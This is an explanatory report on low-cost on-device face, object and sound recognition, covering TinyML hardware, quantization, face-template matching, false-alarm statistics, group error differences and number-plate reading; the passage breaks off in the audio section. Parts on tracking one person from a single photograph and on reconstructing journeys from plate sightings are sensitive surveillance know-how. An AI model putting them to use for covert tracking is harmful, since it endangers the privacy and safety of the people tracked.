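# Cheap on-device face, object and sound recognition: privacy and misuse risks

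## Small, cheap devices that see and hear

On-device recognition means running a trained model on the device that holds the camera or microphone, or on a phone paired with it, instead of on a distant server. Such models can detect people, compare faces, pick out spoken words and classify sounds. The cheapest hardware that can run them is the microcontroller, a small, low-power computer on one chip with far less memory than a phone. Engineers call machine learning on these chips TinyML, and often aim to use about a milliwatt of power. Because the devices cost little and can work without a network connection, they raise questions about who can carry out surveillance and what counts as collecting a person's data under privacy law.

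The Person Sensor, a simple example, is a small board with a camera and a microcontroller. Its launch price was $10, according to the electronics site CNX Software. A larger machine, such as a kiosk, reads the board's output over a wire. According to the guide from its maker, Useful Sensors, the output gives the number of faces in view, the position of each one in the frame and whether it points towards the lens. The 39-byte message contains no picture, and the company provided no way to read one out. Pete Warden, who designed the board, also co-wrote *Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022), which describes a simpler person detector with three pins, two for power and one that carries a signal while somebody is present.

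### From a camera frame to "someone is here"

*MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a set of standard tests for microcontrollers, includes a person detector that shows how a chip turns an image into a simple signal. The image sensor converts the light falling on it into a grid of numbers. Software shrinks the grid to 96 by 96 pixels, which discards most of the detail. A *model*, a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, then turns the small frame into two scores, one for "person" and one for "no person". If the "person" score clears a threshold chosen by the designer, the chip raises the signal on its output pin. The next frame can then overwrite the old one in memory. The Person Sensor repeats this cycle about seven times a second. The benchmark's detector takes up 325 KB and classifies about 86% of its test images correctly.

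The model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and *training* sets them. A computer runs the model on images that are already labeled, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, many times over. For *Wake Vision*, Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) assembled almost six million images for training person detectors, and their best training recipe also reached about 86%, on a different set of test images. *Inference* is running the finished model on a new frame, with the weights frozen. Heydari and Mahmoud (2025) observe in *Tiny Machine Learning and On-Device Inference* that, in commercial products, training is likely to happen in one central place and inference inside each device.

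That split affects who can own a recognition device. Banbury and colleagues estimate that labelling six million images by hand would cost about $600,000. They released their automatically labelled set, along with models, for anyone to use, so a buyer doesn't have to repeat the work. The finished model is a small file that costs nothing to copy.

The file still has to fit on the chip. Training commonly stores each weight as a 32-bit number. *Quantization*, the most common form of compression on microcontrollers, replaces it with an 8-bit integer, which can take only 256 values. Saha, Sandha and Srivastava (2022), in *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware*, describe the usual scheme, which maps each real number to an integer through a scale factor and an offset:

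*r* ≈ *s* × (*q* − *z*)

Here *r* is the original weight, *q* the integer the chip stores, *s* the scale factor and *z* the integer that stands for zero. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1, with *z* = 0 and *s* = 1/127. A weight of 0.3 becomes the integer 38, which the chip reads as 38/127, or 0.299. The rounding changes the weight slightly, but storing it takes 8 bits instead of 32. The spoken-word detector in *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025) has 27,649 parameters, which fill 108 KB at 32 bits each and would fill about 27 KB at 8 bits. Saha and colleagues report that inference also runs two to three times faster.

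This rounding reduces accuracy, though often only slightly. *STEdgeFormer* (2026) tests a small language model with its weights stored in 8 bits and some sensitive intermediate values in 16. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next piece of text, rose only from 7.36 to 7.39. Designers can also prune a network by deleting connections that contribute little to the result. Heydari and Mahmoud report that pruning can shrink a network up to 13 times without much loss.

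### Three tiers of hardware

Recognition runs on microcontrollers, on phones and the glasses paired with them, or on servers that receive pictures from networked cameras. According to Saha and colleagues, a typical microcontroller has 128 KB of working memory and a phone has 4 GB, about 30,000 times as much. *Widening Access to Applied Machine Learning with TinyML* (Janapa Reddi, Plancher and colleagues, 2021) compares the power and price of all three kinds of hardware, but its prices are now five years old.

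The Person Sensor is no longer sold. The retailer Core Electronics' page *Person Sensor by Useful Sensors* lists DFRobot's *Gravity* sensor as its replacement. This camera board detects up to ten people within three metres and works without an internet connection. The distributor Farnell listed it at about $15 in August 2026. For smart glasses, Gangwar (2026), in *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet*, reported prices of $449 for the camera-equipped Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 and $249 for the Meta Adventurer.

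| Tier | Working memory | Power in use | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 128–512 KB (Heydari and Mahmoud) | 25–300 mW during inference (Heydari and Mahmoud) | $5–10 for a common chip in 2022 (Saha and colleagues); about $15 for a board with a camera in 2026 (Farnell) |
| Phone, or glasses paired with one | 4 GB in a phone (Saha and colleagues) | about 8 W for a phone (Janapa Reddi and colleagues) | about $750 for a phone in 2021 (Janapa Reddi and colleagues); $249–449 for glasses in 2026 (Gangwar) |
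| Networked camera with a server | 16 GB on one server processor (Janapa Reddi and colleagues) | 250 W for that processor (Janapa Reddi and colleagues) | about $9,000 for that processor in 2021 (Janapa Reddi and colleagues) |

The server row gives the price of one processor, excluding the camera and the rest of the machine. But an operator can connect many cameras to one server, so the cost per camera may be far lower than $9,000.

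The most capable microcontrollers also now far exceed the typical figures. The STM32N6, a chip from the European manufacturer STMicroelectronics, has 4.2 MB of working memory and a neural accelerator, which is circuitry dedicated to the multiplications and additions that models consist of. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), a survey, puts chips with built-in accelerators in a separate class. The retailer Core Electronics' page *Grove* listed one camera board with such a chip for 34.70 Australian dollars in August 2026, so hobbyists can still afford the extra capability.

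### Five kinds of sensor, and what each sends out

Price and memory leave open what information leaves the device. Stewart, Moss and colleagues (2024), in *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors*, sort sensors into five kinds according to their connection and the place where any model runs. A camera over a shop door could belong to any of them:

- **Traditional sensor.** The camera runs no model and typically has no internet connection. Its pictures stay put until somebody deliberately transfers them.
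- **Internet of Things (IoT) sensor.** The camera sends its pictures over the internet more or less as it takes them, almost always to a central store. Models rarely analyse them, even there.
- **AIoT sensor.** The same full stream goes to a cloud server, and a model on the server looks for people. Without a connection the camera loses much of its function.
- **Edge AI sensor.** The camera shares the work of inference with a nearby device such as a phone. It may pass on raw pictures or only results.
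- **TinyML sensor.** The whole model runs on the camera's own microcontroller. What goes out is often the minimum that the task requires, such as "person at the door", and the device keeps few pictures or none.

The word "often" in the TinyML definition matters because nothing in the hardware limits a microcontroller to one-bit answers. *Is Low Power Enough?* (Lee, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford camera board built around the STM32N6 for monitoring wildlife and remote equipment. The board runs object detection entirely on the chip, as a TinyML sensor should, but it also writes every full frame to a memory card and sends a cropped picture of the detected object by radio. Its designers chose to keep the picture, while the Person Sensor's designer chose to withhold it. How far withholding the picture protects anyone depends on the whole device, not only on where its model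 runs.

### How long a battery lasts

A hidden or remote device can run only as long as its power supply lasts. Battery life in hours is the stored energy in watt-hours divided by the average power in watts. A battery of 11.1 watt-hours, about what a small phone carries, lasts 11.1 ÷ 0.3 = 37 hours at 300 milliwatts, the upper end of Heydari and Mahmoud's range for inference on a microcontroller, so somebody has to come back every day and a half. At 1 milliwatt the same battery lasts 11,100 hours, so the device can stay in place for about 462 days.

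Camera boards on sale have a battery life much closer to the 37 hours. The Person Sensor draws about 150 milliwatts, which would empty the battery in three days. DFRobot lists its replacement at 100 milliamps and 3.3 to 5 volts, or 330 to 500 milliwatts, which would empty it in 22 to 34 hours. Cool Components' *Grove* page lists 350 milliwatts for a board with a neural accelerator. In 2022, Warden and colleagues gave less than a milliwatt as TinyML's target but expected early self-contained sensors to suit products with mains power.

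Designers narrow the gap with a wake-up cascade, in which a small detector stays on all the time and switches on a stronger model only when there is something to examine. The average power is then roughly

*P*<sub>average</sub> = *P*<sub>detector</sub> + *f* × *P*<sub>model</sub>

where *f* is the fraction of the time that the stronger model is awake. With a 1-milliwatt detector and a 300-milliwatt model awake 1% of the time, the average is 4 milliwatts and the battery lasts about 116 days. If the model is awake 10% of the time, the average rises to 31 milliwatts and the battery lasts 15 days. False alarms alone can make that difference. A detector that checks once a second and errs on one empty frame in a hundred would wake the model some 860 times a day, and at ten seconds a time that already adds up to a tenth of the day.

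Phones have long used a tiny word detector to start up the rest of the system, and Banbury and colleagues name waking larger models as a main use of person detection. *Towards Contactless Elevators with TinyML using CNN-based Person Detection and Keyword Spotting* (2024) combines person and speech detection on one small board. Once the person detector's score passes 59%, a second model starts listening for a floor number. The developers chose this threshold by trial and error, balancing speed against reliability. On a battery-powered device, the threshold also affects how often someone must replace or recharge the battery.

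A low-power chip is not always the better choice. Lee and colleagues compared the STM32N6 with the Apollo4 Plus, an ultra-low-power microcontroller without an accelerator, on one complete job: wake, take a five-megapixel picture, store it, run object detection and radio out the crop. The STM32N6 drew 421 milliwatts against 219 but finished in 2.5 seconds instead of 25, and so used about a fifth of the energy. They then projected battery life from

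*E*<sub>day</sub> = *P*<sub>standby</sub> × (86,400 − *n* *t*) + *n* *E*<sub>active</sub>

with *n* pictures a day, *t* seconds and *E*<sub>active</sub> joules per picture, and 86,400 seconds in the day. On four AA cells and at a hundred pictures a day, the faster chip would last 381 days and the frugal one 89. Below about four pictures a day the order reverses, because standby power then dominates. The projections are optimistic, since they take standby power from the chips' datasheets and a finished board would draw somewhat more.

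A hundred pictures a day is about one every 14 minutes. That may be enough to catch a slow change such as wildfire smoke, but a person walks past in seconds, so a long-lived camera for people needs a lower-power trigger to decide when to take a picture. It also needs to send little data. Lee and colleagues calculate that one raw five-megapixel picture takes about half an hour to send over LoRa, a long-range radio link with a very low data rate. A 2 KB result takes under two seconds, including a second of processing.

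### What the chips recognise in 2025 and 2026

*Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML*, a 2025 survey, lists person detection, image classification, keyword spotting and the detection of abnormal machine sounds among the most prominent uses of TinyML.

 

The survey also describes standard datasets for several of these tasks, so developers can start from existing data. STMicroelectronics' *SPS 02 STM32 AI Solutions*, a 2025 sales presentation, adds face detection, pose estimation and speech recognition to these tasks. It lists plain microcontrollers for single, still subjects in the best light, and chips with accelerators for several subjects moving faster.

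The Stanford measurements support that division. One object detector, NanoDet-Plus, takes 94 milliseconds per picture on the STM32N6 but 14.4 seconds on the Apollo4 Plus, by which time a passer-by would be gone. The chips also differ in how accurately they can sort photographs into a thousand categories. The best model that fits the Apollo4 Plus is right 62% of the time, while the best that Lee and colleagues ran on the STM32N6 is right 85% of the time, with its weights in extra memory beside the chip. Banbury and colleagues had called this task infeasible on microcontrollers, but the STM32N6 now handles it even with fairly small models. *STResNet & STYOLO* (2026) describes one with three million parameters that takes 18 milliseconds per picture on that chip and was right 70% of the time before compression to 8 bits.

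Recognizing sound takes less memory than recognizing images. Janapa Reddi and colleagues give the size of a small keyword model as about 16 KB, and their students could train one on 30 to 40 recordings of a word. *STEdgeFormer* scores 93% on a standard set of spoken commands, but older and often smaller models in the same comparison score up to 98%.

Telling individuals apart is harder than detecting them, but it too now runs on the smallest chips. *Animal Re-Identification on Microcontrollers* (2025) describes shrinking a model for recognising individual animals from 1.97 MB to 84 KB and running it on an Arduino, a common hobbyist board. The model turns a 64-by-64-pixel picture into a list of numbers that software can compare with others. Its first guess was correct 61% of the time, the same as the large version's, but a broader measure of how well it ranked the candidates fell from 50.1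 to 45.6. The test on the chip used a picture already stored in its program, so it doesn't show how well the model handles blur or bad light in front of a real camera.

Yelchuri and Rashmi (2022) predicted in *A review of TinyML* that the technology would bring "widespread, compact, and inexpensive identifying, tracking, and surveillance applications". The short passage gave no date or count of devices, and they thought the chips best suited to simple questions such as whether a person was there. The forecast has held up on size and price, as a $15 board that counts people shows. Tracking requires more, because a second device has to recognise the person the first one saw. The Person Sensor could assign numbers to at most eight enrolled faces, and Useful Sensors called the function experimental and warned against relying on it alone for security. DFRobot's specification for the replacement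 board lists detection of people and gestures, but no way to enrol an individual.

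## Recognising faces and objects: from noticing a person to naming one

An operator learns little about any one person from a board that only counts people. A camera reveals more as its model performs harder tasks. Suppose a woman walks past a shop with a small camera over its door.

*Detection* means determining that a person, face, object or sound is present, without identifying it. The camera outputs "one person, 8:40", and the shopkeeper learns how busy the street is. *Classification* assigns what the camera has detected to a category, such as an age band. "Woman, 25 to 35" still fits thousands of people, but it is enough for the system to change the advertisement in the window as she approaches.

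*Verification* checks whether a person is who they claim to be, using a single comparison. If the woman works in the shop and taps a staff card at the door, software compares her face with the one on file for that card. The shopkeeper then learns that she used the card herself. *Identification* searches a *gallery*, the stored set of enrolled faces, to find out which of them, if any, is hers. She doesn't have to claim anything, or even notice the camera. If the shopkeeper once enrolled her as a suspected shoplifter, her name appears on a screen as she walks by.

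A gallery can work without names. Software that stores every new face under a number can show that visitor 212 passed on Monday and again on Thursday. Anyone who later learns her name can link it to all those visits.

In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a 2024 presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Watson class age estimation as face "analysis" and use "recognition" only for verification and identification. They complain that press reports confuse analysis with recognition.

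### How software compares two faces

A camera frame goes through five steps on the way to a match. First, a detection model finds the face and a few landmarks, such as the eyes and nose. The smart-home system in STMicroelectronics' *How to personalize smart home with familiar face identification* then discards any face that is too near, too far away, turned to the side or tilted too much. Second, software crops the picture to the face, straightens it and resizes it.

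Third, an encoding model turns the crop into a *face template*, a list of numbers that software can compare with other templates. STMicroelectronics' template has 512 numbers. Developers train the model on photographs of many people until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The trained model also works on new faces, so enrolling somebody can take a single photograph and no further training.

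Templates differ between developers, and Grother and colleagues point out that no standard exists for them. An operator who switches to a better model must therefore remake every template, which is a reason to keep the original photographs.

Fourth, software measures how close the new template is to a stored one. Espressif's *Assignment 3*, a tutorial from the company that makes the ESP32 family of microcontrollers, uses cosine similarity:

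similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, so that only their direction counts. For example, with templates of three numbers, the new face might be (0.6, 0.8, 0), Anna's stored template (0.8, 0.6, 0) and Ben's (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 to Anna and 0.48 to Ben. Some systems use distance instead. For templates of length 1 this is equivalent, because the squared distance is 2 minus twice the similarity, so a similarity of 0.5 is a distance of 1.

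The fifth step applies a threshold, which Espressif's tutorial sets at 0.5, so the device would recognise the new face as Anna and reject Ben. If neither score had reached 0.5, the device would have answered "unknown". Verification makes one such comparison, while identification repeats it for every template in the gallery.

Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people who are enrolled. Grother and colleagues stress that the score is not a probability, so 0.96 doesn't mean a 96% chance that the face is Anna's. Police investigators often work without a threshold. The software returns, say, the eight most similar faces, however low their scores, and a person looks through them.

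### How many faces fit, and how many false alarms follow

Templates take up little room. Suppose each one fills 128 bytes, or 128 numbers of 8 bits. A common ESP32 board has 4 megabytes of permanent storage, which is 4,194,304 bytes:

4,194,304 ÷ 128 = 32,768 faces

The program and its models take up part of that space, so the real limit is lower. Longer templates reduce it further. If each template had 512 numbers, the space would hold 8,192 faces at 8 bits per number, or 2,048 at 32 bits, which is still more than the number of pupils in a large school. Searching is also quick. Comparing one face with 32,768 short templates takes about 4 million multiplications, while making a single template with the smaller of Espressif's two encoding models takes about 460 million operations.

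Errors limit the gallery long before storage does. The *false match rate*, *f*, is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. When somebody who is not enrolled walks past, each comparison correctly rejects them with probability 1 − *f*. All *N* comparisons in the gallery must do so to avoid a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is

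*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If *f* is 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 people are enrolled, *P* is about 1%. A camera on a street with 5,000 passers-by a day would then raise about 50 false alarms daily. With ten people enrolled, it would raise about one every two days.

| People enrolled | False alarms per 5,000 passers-by, *f* = 1 in 100,000 | False alarms per 5,000 passers-by, *f* = 1 in 10,000 |
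|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 476 |
| 32,768 | about 1,400 | about 4,800 |

If one of the 1,000 enrolled people also passes that day and the camera recognises them, the operator gets 51 alerts at the lower error rate, 50 of them false. A camera with a full gallery and the higher error rate would raise an alert for nearly everyone who passed.

The formula assumes that every comparison has the same chance of a false match and that the results are independent, and neither is true of real faces. Grother and colleagues added a picture of Ngan to a gallery of 12 million mugshots, then searched it with a photograph of her sister. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, though with weak scores. The average number of false matches per search is *N* × *f* even when the comparisons are related, but some people are then falsely matched more often than others. For example,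 a man who looks like somebody in the gallery may set off the alarm every time he goes to work.

A video camera that takes several frames a second also has several chances to misidentify the same face. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) allows for this by counting at most one false alarm per person, however many frames produce one. Grother and colleagues note that some search algorithms hold the false-alarm rate steady as the gallery grows. The formula overstates the risk of false alarms for those algorithms.

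### What developers have measured on small chips

Espressif publishes results for two encoding models that run on its microcontrollers, tested on IJB-C, a standard collection of unposed photographs and video frames. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the smaller model accepts 90.03% of genuine pairs and the larger one 93.94%, so the right-hand column of the table applies to both. A higher threshold could reduce false matches to 1 in 100,000 comparisons, but the models would then miss more than the 6 to 10% of genuine pairs they miss now.

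Whether this works on people who are walking depends on the chip. Espressif's *Performance*, a page for an older software release, lists recognition times of 5 to 13 seconds per face on the original ESP32 and 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on its successor, the ESP32-S3. On the more powerful ESP32-P4, the two current models take about 0.09 and 0.19 seconds.

Academic prototypes often take the simpler route of training a classifier on the particular people it should recognise. *Extreme Edge Computing for Secure and Private Multimodal Biometric Identification* (de la Torre, Rincón and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on an original ESP32 and meant for a door with one authorised user. The researchers took 200 photographs of that person with the device's own camera, added 600 pictures of empty rooms and a public set of strangers' faces, and trained a model to sort each picture into "authorized",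 "unknown" or "background". They held back a fifth of the pictures to check the model.

The compressed model wrongly accepted 1.9% of the strangers and rejected the authorised person 16.2% of the time. One passage of the paper gives 3.3% for false acceptances, but the results table supports 1.9%. The 16.2% figure is rough because it is based on only 40 pictures, a fifth of 200. A false acceptance rate of 1.9% may be tolerable at a private door that few strangers try. On the street with 5,000 passers-by, it would mean 95 false alarms a day with one person enrolled, compared with one every two days for Espressif's template models at their published setting.

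De la Torre and colleagues give a much lower figure, 0.12%, for the whole system, which also checks the speaker's voice. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, by multiplying the 1.9% by the voice model's 6.25%. That is correct only if strangers who fool one model are no more likely than other strangers to fool the second. By the same reasoning, the system would reject the legitimate user 23.5% of the time.

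A person detector wakes the system, and it catches only 32% of the people in any one frame. The researchers argue that this is good enough because somebody at a door stays in view. After *n* frames the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.68<sup>*n*</sup>, which passes 90% at the sixth frame, or about eight seconds. A pedestrian who crosses the view in three seconds gets two frames and a 54% chance of being detected. Even that figure assumes that detections in different frames are independent, but the researchers found that the detector tends to miss people at the edge of the picture, who may well stay there.

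In *Smart Minion*, Chen, Gao and Liang reported far better results in 2023 for a door device with under $7 of parts. They photographed seven people more than 2,500 times at different hours, angles and distances, and trained a 158 KB classifier to tell them apart. It was right every time for six people and 96.8% of the time for the seventh. But the camera stayed in nearly the same position throughout, and the reported accuracy covers only the seven people and an empty scene. They report that the model's confidence fell below 70% for strangers, compared with over 90% for enrolled people, but don't say how many strangers they tried. Photographs sometimes fooled the device, so they added a hand-gesture check.

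Both prototypes show that a chip costing a few dollars can tell a handful of cooperative people apart. Espressif's figures are the better guide to picking a face out of a crowd, although they too come from stored pictures rather than a camera in the street.

### How far ahead large models are

NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, and runs them on server processors. Their accuracy has improved sharply. According to Grother and colleagues, the 2018 algorithm of the US company Rank One Computing missed 31% of the people it should have found in a gallery of 1.6 million, and its 2023 algorithm missed under 0.3%. The threshold in this test gave a false alarm for 1% of searches, the same rate as in the example with 50 false alarms a day, but with a gallery 1,600 times as large. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese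 company NEC.

Large models have kept improving since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in NIST's mugshot searches, the largest of them against 12 million people. On visa and border pictures, it made over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 submission. The announcement contains no error rates, so it is unclear how many misses remain.

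In one-to-one comparisons, Rank One Computing's 2023 algorithm rejected under 0.2% of pairs showing the same person while accepting one in a million pairs showing different people. Espressif's smaller model, tested on IJB-C, rejects about 10% of same-person pairs while accepting one in 10,000 pairs showing different people. Part of the gap comes from the test, since the IJB-C pictures are probably harder. Much of the rest comes from the size of the software. Grother and colleagues contrast two algorithms that use 148 MB and 5.6 GB of memory, while de la Torre and colleagues' whole system ran in under 0.4 MB.

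A phone with 4 GB of memory could hold the smaller of those two algorithms. Phones already compare faces with few errors. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock somebody else's phone with Face ID at about one in a million, and says the chance is higher for twins, siblings and children under 13. But Face ID verifies a cooperative owner at arm's length, and a camera aimed at strangers gets worse pictures.

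### Light, distance, angle and compression

Hom and colleagues measured how well large models find people who are moving and not posing. They reran the best algorithms of 2024 on video from a 2015 evaluation, with thresholds set to allow the same number of false alarms in both years. For the concourse video, for example, the limit was ten false alarms in 48 hours.

| Setting | People enrolled | Missed by the best algorithm of 2015 | Missed by the best algorithm of 2024 |
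|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| News footage of celebrities | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The news footage remains hard because the celebrities' heads are often turned far to one side and the enrolled pictures are unposed too. A good enrolled photograph helps a lot. ROC (2024), formerly Rank One Computing, reported that several algorithms ranked the right person first about 95% of the time when matching frontal and profile mugshots in a gallery of 1.6 million. But police take mugshots at close range in good light.

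Faces are harder to recognise from farther away because they cover fewer pixels. Espressif's models take a face image of 112 by 112 pixels. If a five-megapixel camera has a 60-degree field of view, a face 15 cm wide covers 112 pixels at about three metres. At 640 by 480 pixels, the setting that de la Torre and colleagues used, the face has to be within 75 cm to cover that many. Software can enlarge a smaller face, but it can't restore the lost detail. Long lenses and large models greatly extend the range. Hom and colleagues found that cooperative people could be recognised at 300 metres, even through air turbulence, but that recognition got much worse at 650 metres and beyond.

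Detection on small chips also gets worse with distance. Banbury and colleagues tested their person detectors on separate groups of pictures and calculated an F1 score for each. This score combines the share of people found with the share of detections that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The detectors scored 0.91 when the person filled over 60% of the picture and 0.59 when the person filled less than 10%. The training pictures partly explain the drop, because the researchers had left out people who filled less than 5% of the frame. Models trained on an older set, which included people who appeared much smaller, scored 0.67 on the distant group. A supplier can therefore choose training pictures that make a detector more accurate at a distance but less accurate at close range.

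Lighting had a smaller effect in that test. The detectors scored 0.85 on dark pictures and 0.82 on very bright ones. Posters, paintings and other depictions of people lowered the score more, to 0.71, compared with 0.87 on images without any depiction. Lights controlled by such a detector may therefore stay on in an empty room with a portrait on the wall.

Compression throws away fine detail to make a picture smaller to store or send. Hom and colleagues list it among the causes of poor resolution, but they don't separate its effect from that of distance or old cameras. A model next to the image sensor can in principle work on the frame before compression, but not every design does this. Chen and colleagues' device captures a compressed JPEG, then decodes it for the model.

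### Errors fall unevenly on different groups

Poor light also affects some people more than others. Dark skin reflects less light, so a badly adjusted camera underexposes the face and the encoding model receives less detail. Grother and colleagues therefore hold photographers and camera makers mainly responsible for differences in *missed* matches. These differences are fairly small. One competitive US algorithm missed 0.16% of genuine pairs for people born in one country and 0.54% for those born in another.

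False match rates vary far more, by up to a factor of 1,000 between groups. They are higher for women, the elderly and people from East Asia, South Asia and Africa, and highest for groups such as elderly East Asian women. The differences remain even with pristine photographs. Some algorithms from Chinese developers have their lowest false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the differences arise because models best distinguish the kinds of faces most common in their training data.

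The effect multiplies in a gallery search. In an extreme case, *f* is 1 in a million for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another, and each passer-by is compared with 1,000 enrolled people from their own group. The chance of a false alarm per passer-by is then 0.1% for the first group and 63% for the second. An average over both groups would hide this difference. Grother and colleagues advise operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches, though the system then misses enrolled people from other groups more often.

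Age estimation has the same weakness. Grother and colleagues measured how often an estimator from the company Incode judged 17-year-old males to be 25 or older, which would let them buy restricted goods. With good photographs from applications, it made this error for 0.3% of those from Eastern Europe and 2% of those from East Africa. With border photographs, the figures were 12% and 43%.

Person detection seems to be much more even across groups. Banbury and colleagues' detectors scored 0.93 on people whom annotators perceived as female and 0.91 on those they perceived as male. The scores were 0.94 for young people, 0.91 for middle-aged people and 0.94 for older people, though the test set had only 276 pictures of the last group. The breakdown doesn't cover skin colour. Scores fell to 0.77 where annotators couldn't tell the gender and 0.71 where they couldn't tell the age, perhaps because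 those people were far away or facing the other way.

The face-matching prototypes on small chips have no comparable breakdown by group, and one wasn't possible because one prototype enrolled a single person and the other seven. Espressif's percentages are averages over everyone in the test. Since even large models perform so differently across groups, a buyer has no grounds to assume that a compressed one works equally well for all of them.

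### Where the names come from

When a face matches a stored template, the system returns whatever label the operator saved with it. The camera can name a stranger only if somebody has already linked a picture of that stranger to a name. A doorbell's owner enrols the family, an employer has staff card photographs, and a government has mugshots and the photographs from visas and passports. Someone without such a collection can use a face search service to search photographs on the web, or use a platform whose users have already supplied faces and names. This is why Meta's NameTag feature for smart glasses raises different concerns from a doorbell.

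A gallery of 12 million templates, at 128 bytes each, takes up 1.5 GB and fits on a memory card. But with a false match rate *f* of one in 100,000 comparisons, each search would return 120 wrong people on average. To keep false alarms to 1% of searches, *f* would have to be below one in a billion. Naming arbitrary strangers therefore requires large models, running on a server or a good phone, though a small camera can still send them a cropped face.

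Looking for one person is much easier. With a single template enrolled, Espressif's models would raise about one false alarm every two days on the street with 5,000 passers-by. They would recognise the person in about nine in ten comparisons if the pictures were as good as those in the test. The operator needs only a photograph of the person, which an acquaintance or former partner usually has.

Galleries also go out of date. Grother and colleagues found that recognition works best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. It often fails when somebody enrolled at about 12 returns ten years later, because children's faces change quickly. Accuracy declines slowly for adults, so a photograph can remain useful for a decade or more.

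### Number plates and other objects that stand in for people

A camera can also track people through the things they own, most clearly through a car's number plate. Authorities give each registered vehicle its own plate, designed to be legible from a distance. A plate reader needs no face template. It finds the car and then the plate, crops the picture and turns each character into text.

Finding the car is ordinary object detection, and the training material is free. Banbury and colleagues applied their automatic labelling method to cars and obtained 157,668 pictures, twelve times as many as the older method yields, with an estimated 4.8% of the labels wrong. Reading the plate takes more pixels. A European plate is 52 cm wide and a car about 1.8 metres. If the car fills a frame 96 pixels wide, the plate is 28 pixels across, or four per character, which is too few to read. In a five-megapixel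 picture, the same plate is about 750 pixels across. A device can find the car in the small frame and then read the plate in the larger picture.

Chips with neural accelerators are fast enough to read number plates. In the 94 milliseconds that Lee and colleagues' object detector needs on the STM32N6, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.3 metres. Sorting characters into 36 letters and digits is also a smaller task than the thousand-category sorting the chip already handles. These results make plate reading on a cheap board plausible, but they come from a camera for wildlife and remote equipment, and headlights, rain and motion blur would make plates harder to read.

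If a model reads each character correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it reads a seven-character number plate correctly 93% of the time (0.99<sup>7</sup>). A misreading doesn't usually cause a false alarm, because the wrong text would have to match another plate on the operator's list. Lengthening that list therefore adds far fewer false alarms than enlarging a gallery of faces.

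Anyone with access to the vehicle register can trace a number plate to the registered keeper, who may not be the driver. Neighbours and relatives often know whose car it is without looking it up. An operator can also reconstruct a journey without knowing anyone's name by matching the same plate at two cameras. At 16 bytes per sighting for the plate and time, 4 megabytes can hold 262,144 sightings, or more than seven weeks of traffic on a road with 5,000 cars a day.

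Less official objects, such as a cargo bike or a dog, can serve the same purpose if they are distinctive enough. The animal-recognition model for the Arduino gets its first guess wrong about four times in ten, so it can't prove who walked past on a given morning. But if a dog passes at the same hour every day, the camera has many chances to recognise it.

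## Recognising words, voices and sounds

Unlike a camera, a microphone can pick up what happens behind it or on the other side of a door, and small chips can now analyse its signal in four ways. *Keyword spotting* listens continuously for a small fixed set of words, such as "Alexa". *Transcription* turns any speech into text. *Speaker recognition* determines whose voice it is, either by checking one claimed identity or by searching a set of stored voices for a match. *Sound-event detection* picks out noises such as gunshots, screams or breaking glass.

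Keyword spotting and simple sound-event detection fit on the cheapest microcontrollers. Transcription now runs on chips costing about $5, provided they have several megabytes of extra memory. Speaker recognition also fits on microcontrollers, but the tested version recognises only one person repeating set phrases.

### From sound wave to label

A microphone for speech typically measures air pressure 16,000 times a second. Software cuts this stream into short overlapping frames and uses a Fourier transform to calculate how much energy each frame has at each frequency. The results form a *spectrogram*, a picture with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis and brightness showing energy. A vowel appears as a few bright bands and an "s" as a smear near the top.

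Most small systems then group the frequencies on the mel scale, which mimics the ear's finer resolution at low pitches. A common formula is

*m* = 2595 × log<sub>10</sub>(1 + *f*/700)

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers 133 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 covers only 24, so the high frequencies can share a few wide bands. Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting*, reduced a one-second clip to 15 values for each of 63 frames, or 945 numbers instead of 16,000. A neural network with 14,400 parameters turned those numbers into scores for ten words, such as "yes" and "stop", and reached an F1 score of 0.924.

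Preparing the sound often takes longer than running the network on it. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a wake-word detector that takes 370 milliseconds per check on a slow microcontroller, with 361 spent preparing the sound and nine running the network.

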